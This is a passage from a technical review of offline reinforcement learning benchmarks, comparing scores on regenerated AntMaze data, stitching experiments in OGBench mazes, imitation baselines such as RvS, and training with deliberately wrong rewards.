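|---|---|---|
| Episodes in a million steps | About 10,700 | 1,000 |
| After the Ant reaches the goal | The test episode ends | The episode continues and rewards accumulate |
| Starts and goals in the data | From hand-picked sets | Random |
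| Goal in the test | One fixed location | Random, if the researcher uses the stored test environment |
| Goal's coordinates | Separate from the observation | One part of the observation |

The time limit is 1,000 steps in both, so it cannot explain a difference in scores on this dataset.

### An early report of failure

A user's report suggested that these changes mattered. In *Has Offline RL success on antmaze been reproduced with Minari's antmaze datasets* (issue 296 in Minari's GitHub repository), perrin-isir described training IQL on the regenerated data with the settings that had worked on D4RL, including subtracting 1 from every reward. IQL succeeded in the U-shaped maze but did poorly on `medium-play` and `large-play`, though the Ant could reach some very easy targets.

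The user noticed that in many episodes the Ant reached the goal after 200 or 300 steps, then stood still and kept collecting rewards. Only about 250,000 of the million steps were useful. To test whether this was the cause, the user generated `medium-play` again and cut each episode off after its first success, but IQL did no better. Switching to an older version of MuJoCo didn't help either.

The reward shift may explain why shortening the episodes made no difference. After the subtraction, every step at the goal earns 0, so staying there has the same value as ending the episode there. The extra steps take up space in the dataset but don't change which route is best. The finding comes from one user's report, which gives no scores, but later results are consistent with it.

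### The 2026 scores

In November 2026, Younis and colleagues published scores for six methods on version 2 of the regenerated data. They used the CORL implementations and settings unchanged, trained each method with three seeds, and averaged the scores of the best checkpoints. They recommend comparing these scores with CORL's best-checkpoint scores, as the next table does. BC-10% is behavioural cloning on the 10% of episodes with the highest returns.

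| Method | Average, original | Average, regenerated | `large-play`, original | `large-play`, regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 24.0 | 47.0 | 0.5 | 20.0 |
| BC-10% | 30.6 | 44.0 | 13.5 | 22.7 |
| TD3+BC | 30.1 | 55.5 | 1.3 | 32.7 |
| AWAC | 31.4 | 72.8 | 0.5 | 86.7 |
| CQL | 61.8 | 31.9 | 34.8 | 20.7 |
| IQL | 72.0 | 48.6 | 53.5 | 29.0 |

IQL drops from first place to third, CQL falls from second place to last, and AWAC moves into first. IQL's average is now less than 2 points above behavior cloning's, compared with 48 points on the original data.

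The checkpoint rule does not explain cloning's improvement. Cloning scored 0 on `large-play` in 2020 and only 0.5 with CORL's best checkpoints, compared with 20.0 on the regenerated data.

Younis and colleagues describe IQL's results as close to CORL's where a direct comparison exists, citing 87.7 against 87.5 on `umaze`. However, 87.5 is Kostrikov and colleagues' 2021 score, and CORL's best-checkpoint score on the v2 dataset is 84.0. The agreement also does not extend to the harder mazes. On `medium-diverse`, IQL's score fell from 83.5 to 21.3.

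### AWAC's scores may rest on ten-episode tests

AWAC's lead is probably smaller than it looks. Younis and colleagues tested policies for 10 to 100 episodes, depending on the algorithm. All six of AWAC's AntMaze scores are multiples of 3⅓, such as 26.7 and 56.7, which is the pattern that three runs of ten test episodes each would produce. The other five methods have scores that are possible only with more episodes.

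Shorter tests are noisier, so picking the best one inflates the score more. The next table assumes that a policy's success rate stays constant and that each run has 20 tests, which is CORL's usual number for AntMaze:

| True success rate | Expected best test, 100 episodes each | Expected best test, 10 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 30 |
| 30% | 39 | 58 |
| 60% | 69 | 87 |

On `large-diverse`, AWAC scored 26.7 and cloning 16.0. Two equally good policies with success rates of about 10 per cent could differ by that much by chance. On `large-play`, AWAC's 86.7 is consistent with a true success rate of about 60 per cent, which is still well above what the other methods' scores imply. AWAC therefore probably leads on `large-play`, but its average of 72.8 is not comparable with the others. Testing the saved policies again for the same number of episodes would show how large the lead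 is.

### What the new order implies about the methods

The drop in IQL's and CQL's scores does not depend on AWAC's tests. IQL lost 23 points on average and CQL lost 30, while plain behavioral cloning gained 23. The results come from three seeds with no published spread, so small differences mean little, but random error is unlikely to explain changes this large across six datasets.

Cloning may have scored higher here because the policy received the goal's coordinates as part of the observation, so it no longer had to average actions from episodes with different destinations. Younis and colleagues do not specify whether their policies received the goal, but goal-conditioned cloning in *HIQL* scored 23.1 on the original `large-play` data, close to the 20.0 here. Random test goals could also help cloning, because some would be close to the start.

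The settings may also be a cause. Younis and colleagues did not tune them for the new data, and settings that suited IQL and CQL on the original recordings may work poorly on the new ones. Younis and colleagues also note that CQL was the only one of the six methods trained without state normalisation. This is a weaker explanation, because CQL did well on the original data in the same configuration, and the ReBRAC paper found that this normalisation usually makes little difference.

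The new ranking therefore doesn't establish that AWAC is a better algorithm than IQL, or that the older IQL scores were wrong. Tarasov and colleagues reproduced IQL's scores in the harder mazes on the original data with independent code. But the new ranking does undermine a broader conclusion people could draw from those scores, that IQL and CQL are better than imitation at navigating large mazes with sparse rewards. The task is still the same on the regenerated data, but the advantage has largely disappeared, so it must depend on details of the recordings, the test or the settings.

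Changing these details one at a time could show which matter. Researchers could first train cloning and IQL on the regenerated data with and without the goal's coordinates, then test every policy on both fixed and random goals. If IQL still scored lower than before, they could tune it on the new data. So far, there is much more evidence from repeated experiments for AntMaze than for Kitchen, since neither CORL nor the Minari paper reports Kitchen scores.

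## Experiments on whether the tasks require stitching

The regenerated AntMaze data differ from the originals in several ways at once, so they cannot show which property of the data a method depends on. Other experiments change the data deliberately, mostly to test whether a method can stitch.

Fu and colleagues introduced AntMaze to test stitching with a more complicated robot than the ball in Maze2D. But Park and colleagues, comparing OGBench with earlier benchmarks, mark D4RL's AntMaze as not testing stitching and Franka Kitchen as testing it. They base their AntMaze judgment on *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (2024), for which Ghugare, Geist and colleagues examined the D4RL mazes and recorded new data in them.

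### Ordinary stitching and goal stitching

Part of the disagreement is about what "stitching" means. Ghugare and colleagues list three abilities that researchers call by that name. The first is finding a good but rarely recorded route by recombining pieces of different trajectories. The second is evaluating policies other than the one that recorded the data, and improving on them over several rounds. The third, the subject of their paper, is getting from one state to another when no trajectory contains both.

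Park and colleagues make a similar distinction between ordinary stitching and goal stitching. Ordinary stitching combines the good parts of suboptimal trajectories. Suppose two trajectories run from A to C through B, one with a detour before B and the other with a detour after it. Joining the two direct halves gives a shorter route, but the data already contained a route from A to C. Goal stitching combines trajectories to reach a goal that no single trajectory reaches from the given start, so it is useful even when every trajectory is optimal.

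Fu and colleagues illustrate stitching by joining a trajectory from A to B with one from B to C, which is goal stitching. But they describe Maze2D, which uses the same planner as AntMaze, as a test of joining trajectories to find the shortest path to the goal. Ordinary stitching could be enough for that. Whether AntMaze requires goal stitching depends on what its recordings contain.

### Start–goal pairs that never occur together

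Ghugare and colleagues treat goal stitching as generalisation to new pairs of states. In their example, two policies collect data in an environment with five states. One policy always goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4, and the other from state 2 through state 3 to state 5. States 2 and 4 both appear in the data, but never in the same trajectory.

A policy cloned from all the data, without being given a goal, takes each of the two exits from state 3 half of the time. It therefore gets from state 2 to state 4 in half of its attempts, although neither of the policies that collected the data ever does. Ghugare and colleagues measure stitching by comparing a method's success on pairs of start and goal states that such a cloned policy can connect with its success on pairs taken from a single trajectory.

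Goal-conditioned cloning trains only on goals that come later in the same trajectory, so its training data never pairs state 2 with goal 4. Recording more trajectories from the same two policies would not add that pair, no matter how many were recorded, but Bellman updates can connect state 2 to goal 4 by passing value back through state 3.

Ghugare and colleagues found that most start–goal pairs used for testing in the D4RL mazes are already in the training distribution. The controller that recorded the data started from one region and walked to one of several goal regions, and the test uses similar regions. Their evidence is a map of where the controller was sent. They say this map does not show the exact trajectories, and they give no count of complete routes. Park and colleagues estimate that the longest D4RL AntMaze task takes about 400 steps, so a million steps of data could hold up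 to 2,500 complete routes of that length.

### New recordings in the D4RL mazes

To test for stitching directly, Ghugare and colleagues recorded new data in the same three mazes, with both the ball and the Ant. They kept D4RL's walking policy for the Ant but made two changes:

- **Separate regions.** Each recording policy stays in its own part of the maze, and neighbouring parts overlap only slightly. The test asks for routes from one part to another.
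- **Random directions.** In D4RL's U-shaped maze, the robot always moves right along the top corridor. In the new data it moves both ways, depending on its start and goal.

The second change matters because a policy can otherwise succeed by accident. Ghugare and colleagues showed this with the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that imitates recorded actions given a goal and the recent history. On a five-state problem that required stitching, it succeeded with three of ten seeds. In those three, the model had learned to ignore the goal in the crucial state and repeat the only action recorded there, which happened to be right. In the other seven, it ignored the state and followed the goal in the wrong direction. When the researchers varied the recorded actions so that ignoring the goal no longer worked, all ten seeds failed. On a second small problem, the same change cut the number of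 successful seeds from ten to zero.

In the new mazes, the Decision Transformer and RvS, a simpler form of goal-conditioned cloning, struggled with the unseen pairs. Ghugare and colleagues then changed the goals in half of the training examples. For each one, they found a recorded state close to the original goal, usually in another trajectory, and used a later state from that trajectory as the new goal. The policy therefore trained on pairs that no single trajectory contains. This change improved both methods on five of the six mazes, and by up to a factor of 2.5 across the paper's ten environments. Ten times as much data barely helped the Decision Transformer in the ball mazes, and extra layers did not help.

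These results support the idea that goal-conditioned cloning does well on D4RL because the necessary pairs are in the data. They don't show how much better a value-based method would do, because the main experiments compare only forms of cloning. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) addresses the same weakness differently, by building maximised Q-values into supervised methods.

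### The same maze and robot with different data

OGBench includes value-based methods and allows a more controlled comparison. Its large maze has the same layout as D4RL's, and Park and colleagues recorded three datasets in it with a walking policy and a waypoint controller:

- **Navigate.** A noisy expert walks to one random goal after another, which produces long trajectories.
- **Stitch.** Each trajectory also heads for a goal but covers at most four cells of the maze. An agent may have to join up to eight of them to complete a test route.
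- **Explore.** The walking policy receives a new random direction every ten steps, with a lot of noise added to its actions. The data cover the maze well but contain almost no purposeful movement.

The table also gives the same six methods' scores on D4RL's data, tested on D4RL's single goal instead of OGBench's five. GCIVL is a version of implicit Q-learning that learns only state values. HIQL, which has separate policies for choosing subgoals and actions, uses the same kind of value function.

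| Data in the large maze | Cloning | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL `large-play` | 39 | 58 | 55 | 38 | 74 | 87 |
| D4RL `large-diverse` | 41 | 64 | 64 | 37 | 79 | 87 |
| OGBench navigate | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| OGBench stitch | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| OGBench explore | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The best method on D4RL is also the best on the stitch data, but D4RL scores otherwise predict little about the stitch results. CRL (contrastive RL) is 8 to 13 points behind HIQL on D4RL and 56 points behind on the stitch data. Cloning reaches the D4RL goal in about 40 per cent of attempts but almost never completes the stitch tasks. One would expect this pattern if D4RL's recordings contain complete routes and the stitch recordings do not.

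Park and colleagues say CRL falls because it estimates the value of continuing with the recorded behaviour, whereas HIQL estimates the value of the best behaviour that the data support. But GCIQL also estimates the value of the best behaviour, and it scores below CRL on the stitch data. In the medium maze, CRL scores 53, GCIVL 44 and GCIQL 29. HIQL and GCIVL use the same type of value function, so it can't explain the large gap between them, 67 to 18. HIQL's two-level policy is the likelier cause.

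A low score with the Ant may also have little to do with joining short trajectories. On the large maze's stitch data, QRL scores 84 with the simple point robot and 18 with the Ant. It can evidently combine short trajectories into long routes, but it usually fails to make the Ant walk them.

Shorter trajectories do not always make the task harder, either. In the medium maze, cloning scores 45 on the stitch data and 29 on the navigate data. In the large maze with camera images, it scores 24 on stitch and 4 on navigate. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the image datasets contain the same trajectories as the numerical ones, so the image result is not an effect of different recordings. Perhaps the direction to take is clearer when the goal is only a few cells away. Park and colleagues found that different ways of sampling the policy's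 training goals worked best on the stitch and explore data, so the comparison may change the goal sampling as well as the data.

### Longer routes

OGBench's giant maze is twice the size of its large one, and its longest Ant route takes about 1,000 steps, compared with 400 in D4RL. On the navigate data, HIQL's score drops from 91 in the large maze to 65 in the giant one, CRL's from 83 to 16, and QRL's from 75 to 14. On the giant maze's stitch data, HIQL scores 2 and the other five methods score 0. A method that handles either long routes or short recordings can therefore still fail when a task involves both.

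Newer methods have largely solved this combination. GAS (2025) builds a graph of landmark states, searches it for the shortest path, and sends the robot from one landmark to the next. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) introduces another graph method, BGP, and compares it with GAS over five seeds. CGCIVL (2025) makes GCIVL's value estimates more conservative.

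| Ant dataset | HIQL | CGCIVL | GAS | BGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, navigate | 91 | 91 | 93 | 90 |
| Large, stitch | 67 | 79 | 96 | 93 |
| Large, explore | 4 | 6 | 94 | 97 |
| Giant, navigate | 65 | 73 | 78 | 88 |
| Giant, stitch | 2 | 36 | 88 | 88 |

All four methods score within 3 points of each other on the large maze's navigate data, so that dataset alone would suggest they are equally good, but their scores on the explore data range from 4 to 97. The highest explore score shows that the recordings contain enough information to solve the maze, so the older methods' near-zero scores are due to the methods, not the data. The graph methods don't always succeed with a different robot. With the point robot in the giant maze, GAS scores 0 on the stitch data and BGP scores 99. Bae and colleagues report BGP's best configuration from a search, so its scores benefit from tuning on these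 tasks.

Long routes are hard even when they require no stitching, because errors build up over successive Bellman updates. Jeon and Lee compared methods on a giant maze task with a humanoid robot and a dataset of a billion transitions. One-step bootstrapping scored 3, an n-step version scored 78, and a Monte Carlo method, which learns from recorded outcomes without bootstrapping, scored 79. Success on a long route is therefore weak evidence that a method joined trajectories through Bellman updates.

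Jeon and Lee's own method, DCRL, shortens the chain by splitting recorded segments in half. Values run from 0 to 1 and shrink with distance, so the value of a segment from s to g is the product of its two halves:

V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g), where w is the midpoint.

DCRL learns the shortest pieces first and then combines them. If a goal is 2,000 steps away and each estimate uses 50 recorded steps, an ordinary n-step method needs a chain of 39 estimates, while DCRL needs six levels. Combining pieces this way covers only routes within a trajectory, so a second training objective passes values between trajectories.

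DCRL scored 93 in the humanoid maze, where HIQL scored 25. Across five of OGBench's hardest long tasks, it averaged 64, against 55 for the best earlier method, 21 for HIQL and 16 for goal-conditioned IQL. In a separate test on ten standard tasks, its average fell from 68 to 45 without the objective that connects trajectories, and to 39 without the recursive splitting. DCRL therefore benefits from joining trajectories, but learning accurate values within each trajectory matters at least as much. On one long task, which involves arranging eight cubes, DCRL scored only 5, while SHARSA, a hierarchical method, scored 15.

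These comparisons leave out the methods that score highest on the ordinary AntMaze tasks, such as ReBRAC and the flow policies, because those methods train for a single goal. The included method most similar to a leading D4RL method is goal-conditioned IQL. In Park and colleagues' tests, it scored 55 and 64 on D4RL's two large-maze datasets, but only 7 on the large maze's stitch data and 0 in the giant maze.

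### Random outcomes

D4RL's mazes have no random dynamics. OGBench's teleporter maze is the same size as the large maze but contains two black holes. An Ant that enters either one comes out of one of three white holes at random, and one of the white holes is a dead end.

A method can mistake a lucky exit for one that it can choose. Suppose that walking to the goal takes 200 steps. A nearby teleporter gives three equally likely results: a total trip of 20 steps, a total trip of 200 steps, or the dead end. With a reward of 1 at the goal, the values are:

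| Discount factor | Walking | Teleporter, best result | Teleporter, average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.134 | 0.818 | 0.317 |
| 0.999 | 0.819 | 0.980 | 0.600 |

HIQL's value function is biased towards the best outcomes in the data, so it tends to favour the teleporter in both cases. With a discount factor of 0.999, this is a mistake. With 0.99, even exact values favour the teleporter, because a one-in-three chance of a very short trip outweighs the risk of a dead end. Taking the teleporter would still lower the success rate from 100 to 67 per cent. A low score in this maze can therefore come from the discount factor as well as from optimistic estimates.

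In Park and colleagues' results on the navigate data, HIQL drops from 91 in the large maze to 42 in the teleporter maze, and QRL drops from 75 to 35. CRL, which learns from the outcomes that actually followed each action, drops less, from 83 to 53, and has the highest score in the teleporter maze. The ranking of HIQL and CRL on D4RL would therefore mislead someone choosing a method for a more random environment.

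Teleporters raise the scores of weak methods on the stitch data. Behavioral cloning scores 3 in the large maze and 31 in the teleporter maze, where HIQL scores 36. Bae and colleagues attribute HIQL's success rate of about a third to lucky teleports, so similar scores by other methods are not evidence of stitching.

Bae and colleagues also varied the number of black holes from zero to four, recording new data each time with the same random seed and procedure. On the navigate data, HIQL did well with no black holes but much worse as the number grew. On the stitch data, it failed even with none. It scores 67 in the large maze, though, so the layout of the corridors probably matters too. BGP's success rate stayed high throughout and was still about 90 per cent on the stitch data with four black holes.

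BGP does this by making landmarks in its graph of places where the next few steps are hard to predict. The weight on a move to a landmark depends on all the places that recorded trajectories reached from it. If some of them ended in a dead end, the planner avoids that landmark unless the goal requires it. Replacing these weights with ordinary value estimates cut BGP's average success in the original teleporter maze from 91 to 44 per cent. GAS, which matches BGP on the giant maze's stitch data, scores 39 on both the navigate and stitch data with teleporters.

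### Stitching without Bellman updates

The claim that Bellman updates produce goal stitching assumes that trajectories share a state. In AntMaze they almost never do, because two trajectories would have to match on 29 continuous numbers. Value can therefore pass between trajectories only if the network gives similar values to similar states, and a method without Bellman updates might also benefit from this generalization between similar states.

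Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested the question in their title, *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, with agents that move boxes on a grid. In one experiment, the agents practised moving boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In another, some boxes were already in place during practice, but none were in the test. Monte Carlo methods could also stitch. Methods with Bellman updates did slightly better, but the size of the value network mattered much more.

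The agents learned by trial and error, so the result may not hold for fixed datasets. It also doesn't contradict the finding that extra layers did not help the Decision Transformer, which has no value network. But it weakens the case for attributing a high stitching score to Bellman updates, especially when the compared methods use networks of different sizes.

With several boxes, even agents trained with Bellman updates often failed the diagonal test. Bortkiewicz and colleagues suggest they failed because they reached arrangements of boxes that were absent from training, such as some boxes in the middle quarter and one already in the last. If so, the test measures both whether a network can stitch and how well it handles unfamiliar states.

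### What AntMaze and Kitchen can test

| Dataset | Complete solutions in the data | What a high score can show |
|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, medium and large | Probably many | Selecting good behaviour and ordinary stitching |
| Kitchen `partial` | 17 of 551 demonstrations | Selecting the right demonstrations, or joining others |
| Kitchen `mixed` | None | Goal stitching, but only for scores above 75 |

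A test that doesn't require goal stitching can still require more than imitation. In Tarasov and colleagues' runs on AntMaze's `large-play`, behavioral cloning on the 10% of episodes with the highest returns scored 13.5, while IQL scored 53.5. Value estimates clearly helped there, whether or not the dataset contains trajectories that connect the test start to the test goal. A direct test of goal stitching would be to delete every trajectory that passes close to both points, then retrain the same methods.

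Park and colleagues give Kitchen a single mark for all three of its datasets, but the mark fits only `mixed`, because the other two include complete demonstrations. Most published scores on `mixed` are around 50, well below the 75 that copying the best demonstrations would earn, so differences between them are not evidence about goal stitching. Even the best diffusion planner, at 74.5, does not exceed 75.

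Scores above 75 on `mixed` would be good evidence of goal stitching, but they also require the policy to act sensibly in an arrangement it has never seen, as in the box experiments. Ghugare and colleagues' definition assumes that the goal appears somewhere in the data, and the finished kitchen never appears in `mixed`. A method could be good at joining recorded routes and still fail at the fourth subtask because the arrangement is new.

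## Experiments with imitation and wrong rewards

Offline RL methods are supposed to learn from reward, but a policy can also score well by copying good recordings or just staying close to them. Researchers have tested whether this explains the methods' scores by comparing them with imitation policies and by training the methods on deliberately wrong rewards.

### Three imitation baselines

- **Plain cloning** is ordinary behavioural cloning, which ignores reward.
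- **Filtered cloning** copies only the episodes with the highest returns. A method that beats plain cloning but not this baseline may have learned only which recordings to copy.
- **Conditioned cloning** trains on all episodes but gives the policy an extra input that describes what happened later, such as a state the robot reached or the return it collected. In the test, the researcher supplies the desired goal or a high return.

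*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) tests all three on D4RL. The title is short for "reinforcement learning via supervised learning", the paper's name for conditioned cloning. One version, RvS-G, receives a goal, which is an x-y position in AntMaze and a state with all four subtasks done in Kitchen. The other, RvS-R, receives the average reward over the rest of the episode. Filtered cloning imitates every successful episode in AntMaze and the top tenth of episodes in Kitchen. The table also includes published scores for two value-based methods, CQL and IQL.

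| Dataset | Plain | Filtered | RvS-R | RvS-G | CQL, published | IQL, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze `medium-play` | 0.0 | 42.1 | 4.5 | 58.1 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| AntMaze `medium-diverse` | 0.0 | 37.2 | 7.7 | 67.3 | 53.7 | 70.0 |
| AntMaze `large-play` | 0.0 | 28.0 | 3.5 | 32.4 | 15.8 | 39.6 |
| AntMaze `large-diverse` | 0.0 | 34.3 | 3.7 | 36.9 | 14.9 | 47.5 |
| Kitchen `complete` | 65.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 50.2 | 43.8 | 62.5 |
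| Kitchen `partial` | 38.0 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 51.4 | 49.8 | 46.3 |
| Kitchen `mixed` | 51.5 | 40.0 | 1.1 | 60.3 | 51.0 | 51.0 |

In the four harder mazes, a policy needs some information about the goal. Plain cloning scored 0, while copying only the successful episodes scored between 28 and 42. Over all six mazes, RvS-G averaged 53.5, slightly more than CQL's published 50.6. Emmons and colleagues found this surprising because AntMaze was supposed to require value functions. When they ran CQL themselves, it averaged 11.4.

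The CQL and IQL scores come from v0 of the AntMaze data, and the others come from v2. According to Emmons and colleagues, the versions differ only in the timeout markers for episodes, some of which were wrong in v0. If so, the version should have little effect on the scores of methods that are robust to such errors.

RvS-G's maze scores do not show that learning values is unnecessary. IQL scored higher than RvS-G in all four harder mazes, even though RvS-G is given the goal's location and IQL has to learn it from rewards. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that conditioning on the goal assumes knowledge of how the reward is defined. HIQL, which learns values and is also given the goal, scored over 86 in both large mazes, more than twice RvS-G's scores.

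The case for value functions is much weaker on Kitchen. Plain cloning beat both CQL and IQL on `complete` and slightly beat them on `mixed`. On `partial`, filtered cloning scored 66.0, well above both. That dataset includes some complete demonstrations, so it makes sense to select good recordings. Filtered cloning failed on `complete`, probably because keeping a tenth of fewer than 20 demonstrations leaves only one or two to learn from.

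### Network capacity and the choice of condition

The policies in these experiments have two hidden layers of 1,024 units each, larger than many used in RL. Emmons and colleagues concluded that conditioned cloning needs this capacity because one network has to represent the right behaviour for many goals or returns. They varied the network's width and the amount of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. On Kitchen `complete`, larger networks did better and dropout usually helped, but dropout hurt performance on AntMaze `medium-play`.

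The other main conclusion of *RvS: What is Essential for Offline RL via Supervised Learning?* is that the extra input has to suit the task. On AntMaze and Kitchen, RvS-G, which conditions on goals, scored far higher than RvS-R, which conditions on rewards. The paper suggests that spatial information about the goal helps the policy generalise. On Kitchen, RvS-R scored close to 0, much worse than plain cloning, which ignored the recorded rewards. A low score for conditioned cloning may therefore reflect the choice of condition more than a limit of imitation.

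A policy given a target return also may not achieve it. On a walking dataset that mixes recordings from a mediocre policy and an expert, a target of 100 produced a return of about 70, and a target of 110 produced about 105. The policy had learned to imitate one group or the other and could not produce anything in between. Users have to tune the target, which normally requires test episodes.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) argues that methods such as RvS also fail in random environments, where a high return may be due to luck. Tests on AntMaze cannot reveal this weakness.

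The imitation baselines also need tuning, and their error on held-out recordings poorly predicts their returns. Emmons and colleagues compared three combinations of network width and dropout in Kitchen. The policies predicted held-out actions almost equally well, but their returns differed by up to a factor of 1.4.

### When good recordings are not enough

Defenders of value-based methods reply that imitation depends on having good behaviour to copy. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* supports this with guarantees for tasks where an episode's return is at most 1, as in AntMaze. Cloning's guaranteed maximum loss of return, compared with the best policy, includes the term

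(C − 1) × H / 2,

where H = 1 / (1 − γ) and C measures how poorly the data cover the best policy's behaviour. C is 1 if the best policy produced the data. With a discount factor of 0.99 and C = 1.01, this term is already 0.5, half the maximum return, and more data do not reduce it. The corresponding guarantee for a conservative RL method improves towards zero loss as the dataset grows. These are bounds on the worst case, so they do not predict the scores on any particular maze.

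The paper also tested cloning and CQL on new recordings from AntMaze's scripted expert. In the medium maze, cloning scored 53.2 and CQL 20.8. After the researchers tuned CQL using only the recorded data, it scored 55.9, but its lead over cloning was well within the variation between runs. When the recordings started from more varied places, tuned CQL scored 67.0 and cloning 55.2, which suggests an advantage for CQL but is based on only three runs.

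In the large maze, no method scored above about 5, so expert recordings alone did not make the task easy for either approach. The paper's robot-arm tasks favoured RL more clearly. In a task that required moving an object, opening a drawer and grasping, CQL succeeded 85.7 per cent of the time with noisy recordings, compared with 14.5 per cent for cloning with the same amount of expert data. The noisy recordings included failed attempts, which can be used to train a value function to rate poor actions lower.

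Offline reinforcement learning has a large lead over imitation on the original AntMaze data. In Cetin and colleagues' comparison on v0, IQL with a large network averaged 77.2, while the return-conditioned Decision Transformer averaged 18.7. But the lead depends on the dataset. On the regenerated mazes in 2026, plain behavior cloning came within 2 points of IQL.

### Training on wrong rewards

A method can outperform cloning even when the reward contributes little to its performance. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negated true rewards, then trained five methods and scored the policies by the true reward. The methods included CQL, IQL, the Decision Transformer and ATAC, an actor-critic method designed to be pessimistic about behaviour missing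 from the data.

The experiments used 15 D4RL datasets, five for each of three simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The table shows two of the Hopper datasets. `medium` comes from one partly trained policy, and `medium-replay` from the many policies that an agent went through during training. Cloning scored 53.3 on `medium` and 26.7 on `medium-replay`.

| Dataset | Method | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
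|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `medium` | ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| `medium` | IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| `medium` | CQL | 85.0 | 46.3 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| `medium-replay` | ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| `medium-replay` | IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| `medium-replay` | CQL | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |

On `medium`, ATAC did better with every wrong reward than with the true one, and far better than cloning. Li and colleagues found similar results on `medium` data for Walker2d and on `random` data for Hopper, though all the scores on the latter were low. With expert recordings of Walker2d and HalfCheetah, all five methods reached expert-level scores despite the wrong rewards.

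The policies got some help from the true reward. For every method except the Decision Transformer, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for each dataset and type of reward, and used the true score to choose among them. Choosing this way can favour settings that happen to work, though it can't teach a robot to hop.

### Why staying close to the data can be enough

Li and colleagues attribute these results to both pessimism and how the data were collected. A pessimistic method assigns low values to behaviour that leads outside the recordings, so it learns to stay in situations the data cover, a tendency they call a survival instinct. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the longest recordings usually show the best hopping.

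Suppose every recorded reward is zero and the method gives any unfamiliar state a value of −100. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 50 steps before its recording ends has a value of about −61, and a state 200 steps before the end has a value of about −13. The method therefore selects behaviour that can continue for a long time, which in these recordings means staying upright and moving forward. With negated rewards, the penalty for leaving the data must also outweigh the apparent benefit of falling early.

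For the wrong-reward runs, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which the robot fell, because the data would otherwise have marked a fall as a true ending, which a method could treat as a safe place to stay. Even with the correct reward, removing the falls cut CQL's score on `medium-replay` from 79.7 to 4.4 and IQL's from 61.0 to 6.1. Their failures with wrong rewards on this dataset are therefore weak evidence that they needed the correct reward. ATAC's results are more informative, because without the falls it still scored 99.4 with the correct reward but only 48.1 to 77.2 with wrong rewards.

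The explanation also fits the failures. Because the behaviour in `medium-replay` is varied, a policy can stay within the data in many ways, not all of them good. All HalfCheetah episodes last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality. Outside the expert data, training with wrong rewards on HalfCheetah mostly produced policies no better than behavioural cloning.

Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a standard check on a benchmark. They summarise it as

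J / (J − W),

where J is the best possible return and W is the lowest true return from training with the three wrong rewards. If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's results give about 12 on Hopper `medium` and 1.9 on `medium-replay`. A high value means that good scores are possible without the correct reward, so they are poor evidence of learning from it.

### Applying the test to AntMaze and Kitchen

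Li and colleagues tested neither AntMaze nor Kitchen, so their results do not show that high scores on those benchmarks are independent of reward. Their closest experiment used 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, another benchmark. The effect of wrong rewards on CQL varied widely between tasks. CQL pressed a button in 88 per cent of attempts with the true reward and 83 to 94 per cent with wrong ones. It opened a door in 82 per cent of attempts with the true reward but at most 12 per cent with a wrong one.

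Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, did include Kitchen. They trained advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which uses the same kind of weighted imitation as IQL, on true, constant and zero rewards. It completed an average of 0.2 to 0.5 subtasks with all three. These scores do not support the paper's claim that performance dropped significantly without the true reward. On `mixed`, AWR completed 0.5 subtasks with a constant reward and 0.3 with the true one. Cloning completed about 1.4 subtasks on `complete` in the 2020 results, so all these policies were probably too weak to show whether reward matters.

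Their results on Maze2D are more useful for judging AntMaze, because the recordings for both come from the same kind of planner. On the medium maze, the return was 134.6 with the true reward, 34.5 with a reward of zero everywhere and 44.8 for a random policy. The reward plausibly matters there because the recorded paths lead to many different goals, and the paths alone don't show which goal the test will use.

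Shin and colleagues also show that AWR becomes plain cloning if every reward is zero, because no action then seems better than another. The same reasoning applies to IQL, which scored 53.1 on Hopper `medium` with zero rewards, almost the same as cloning's 53.3. Plain cloning scored 0 in the harder original mazes, which suggests that IQL would also fail there with zero rewards.

The argument does not cover methods such as ReBRAC and CQL, whose penalties still shape the value function when all rewards are zero. Testing them would require new AntMaze runs with the rewards replaced and without any markers that end an episode at the goal, because these can reveal the destination. Li and colleagues added such markers in Meta-World and noted that the data would generally lack a helpful bias without them.

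### Whether value learning is the bottleneck

Even when a method learns useful values from the reward, its policy may not make good use of them. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, separated the two steps by training a value function on one amount of data and a policy on another. They tested many combinations of the two amounts in eight environments, with eight seeds each. Value learning is the main limit if extra data for the value function raises the score more than extra data for the policy does. If the reverse is true, the main limit is in turning values into actions.

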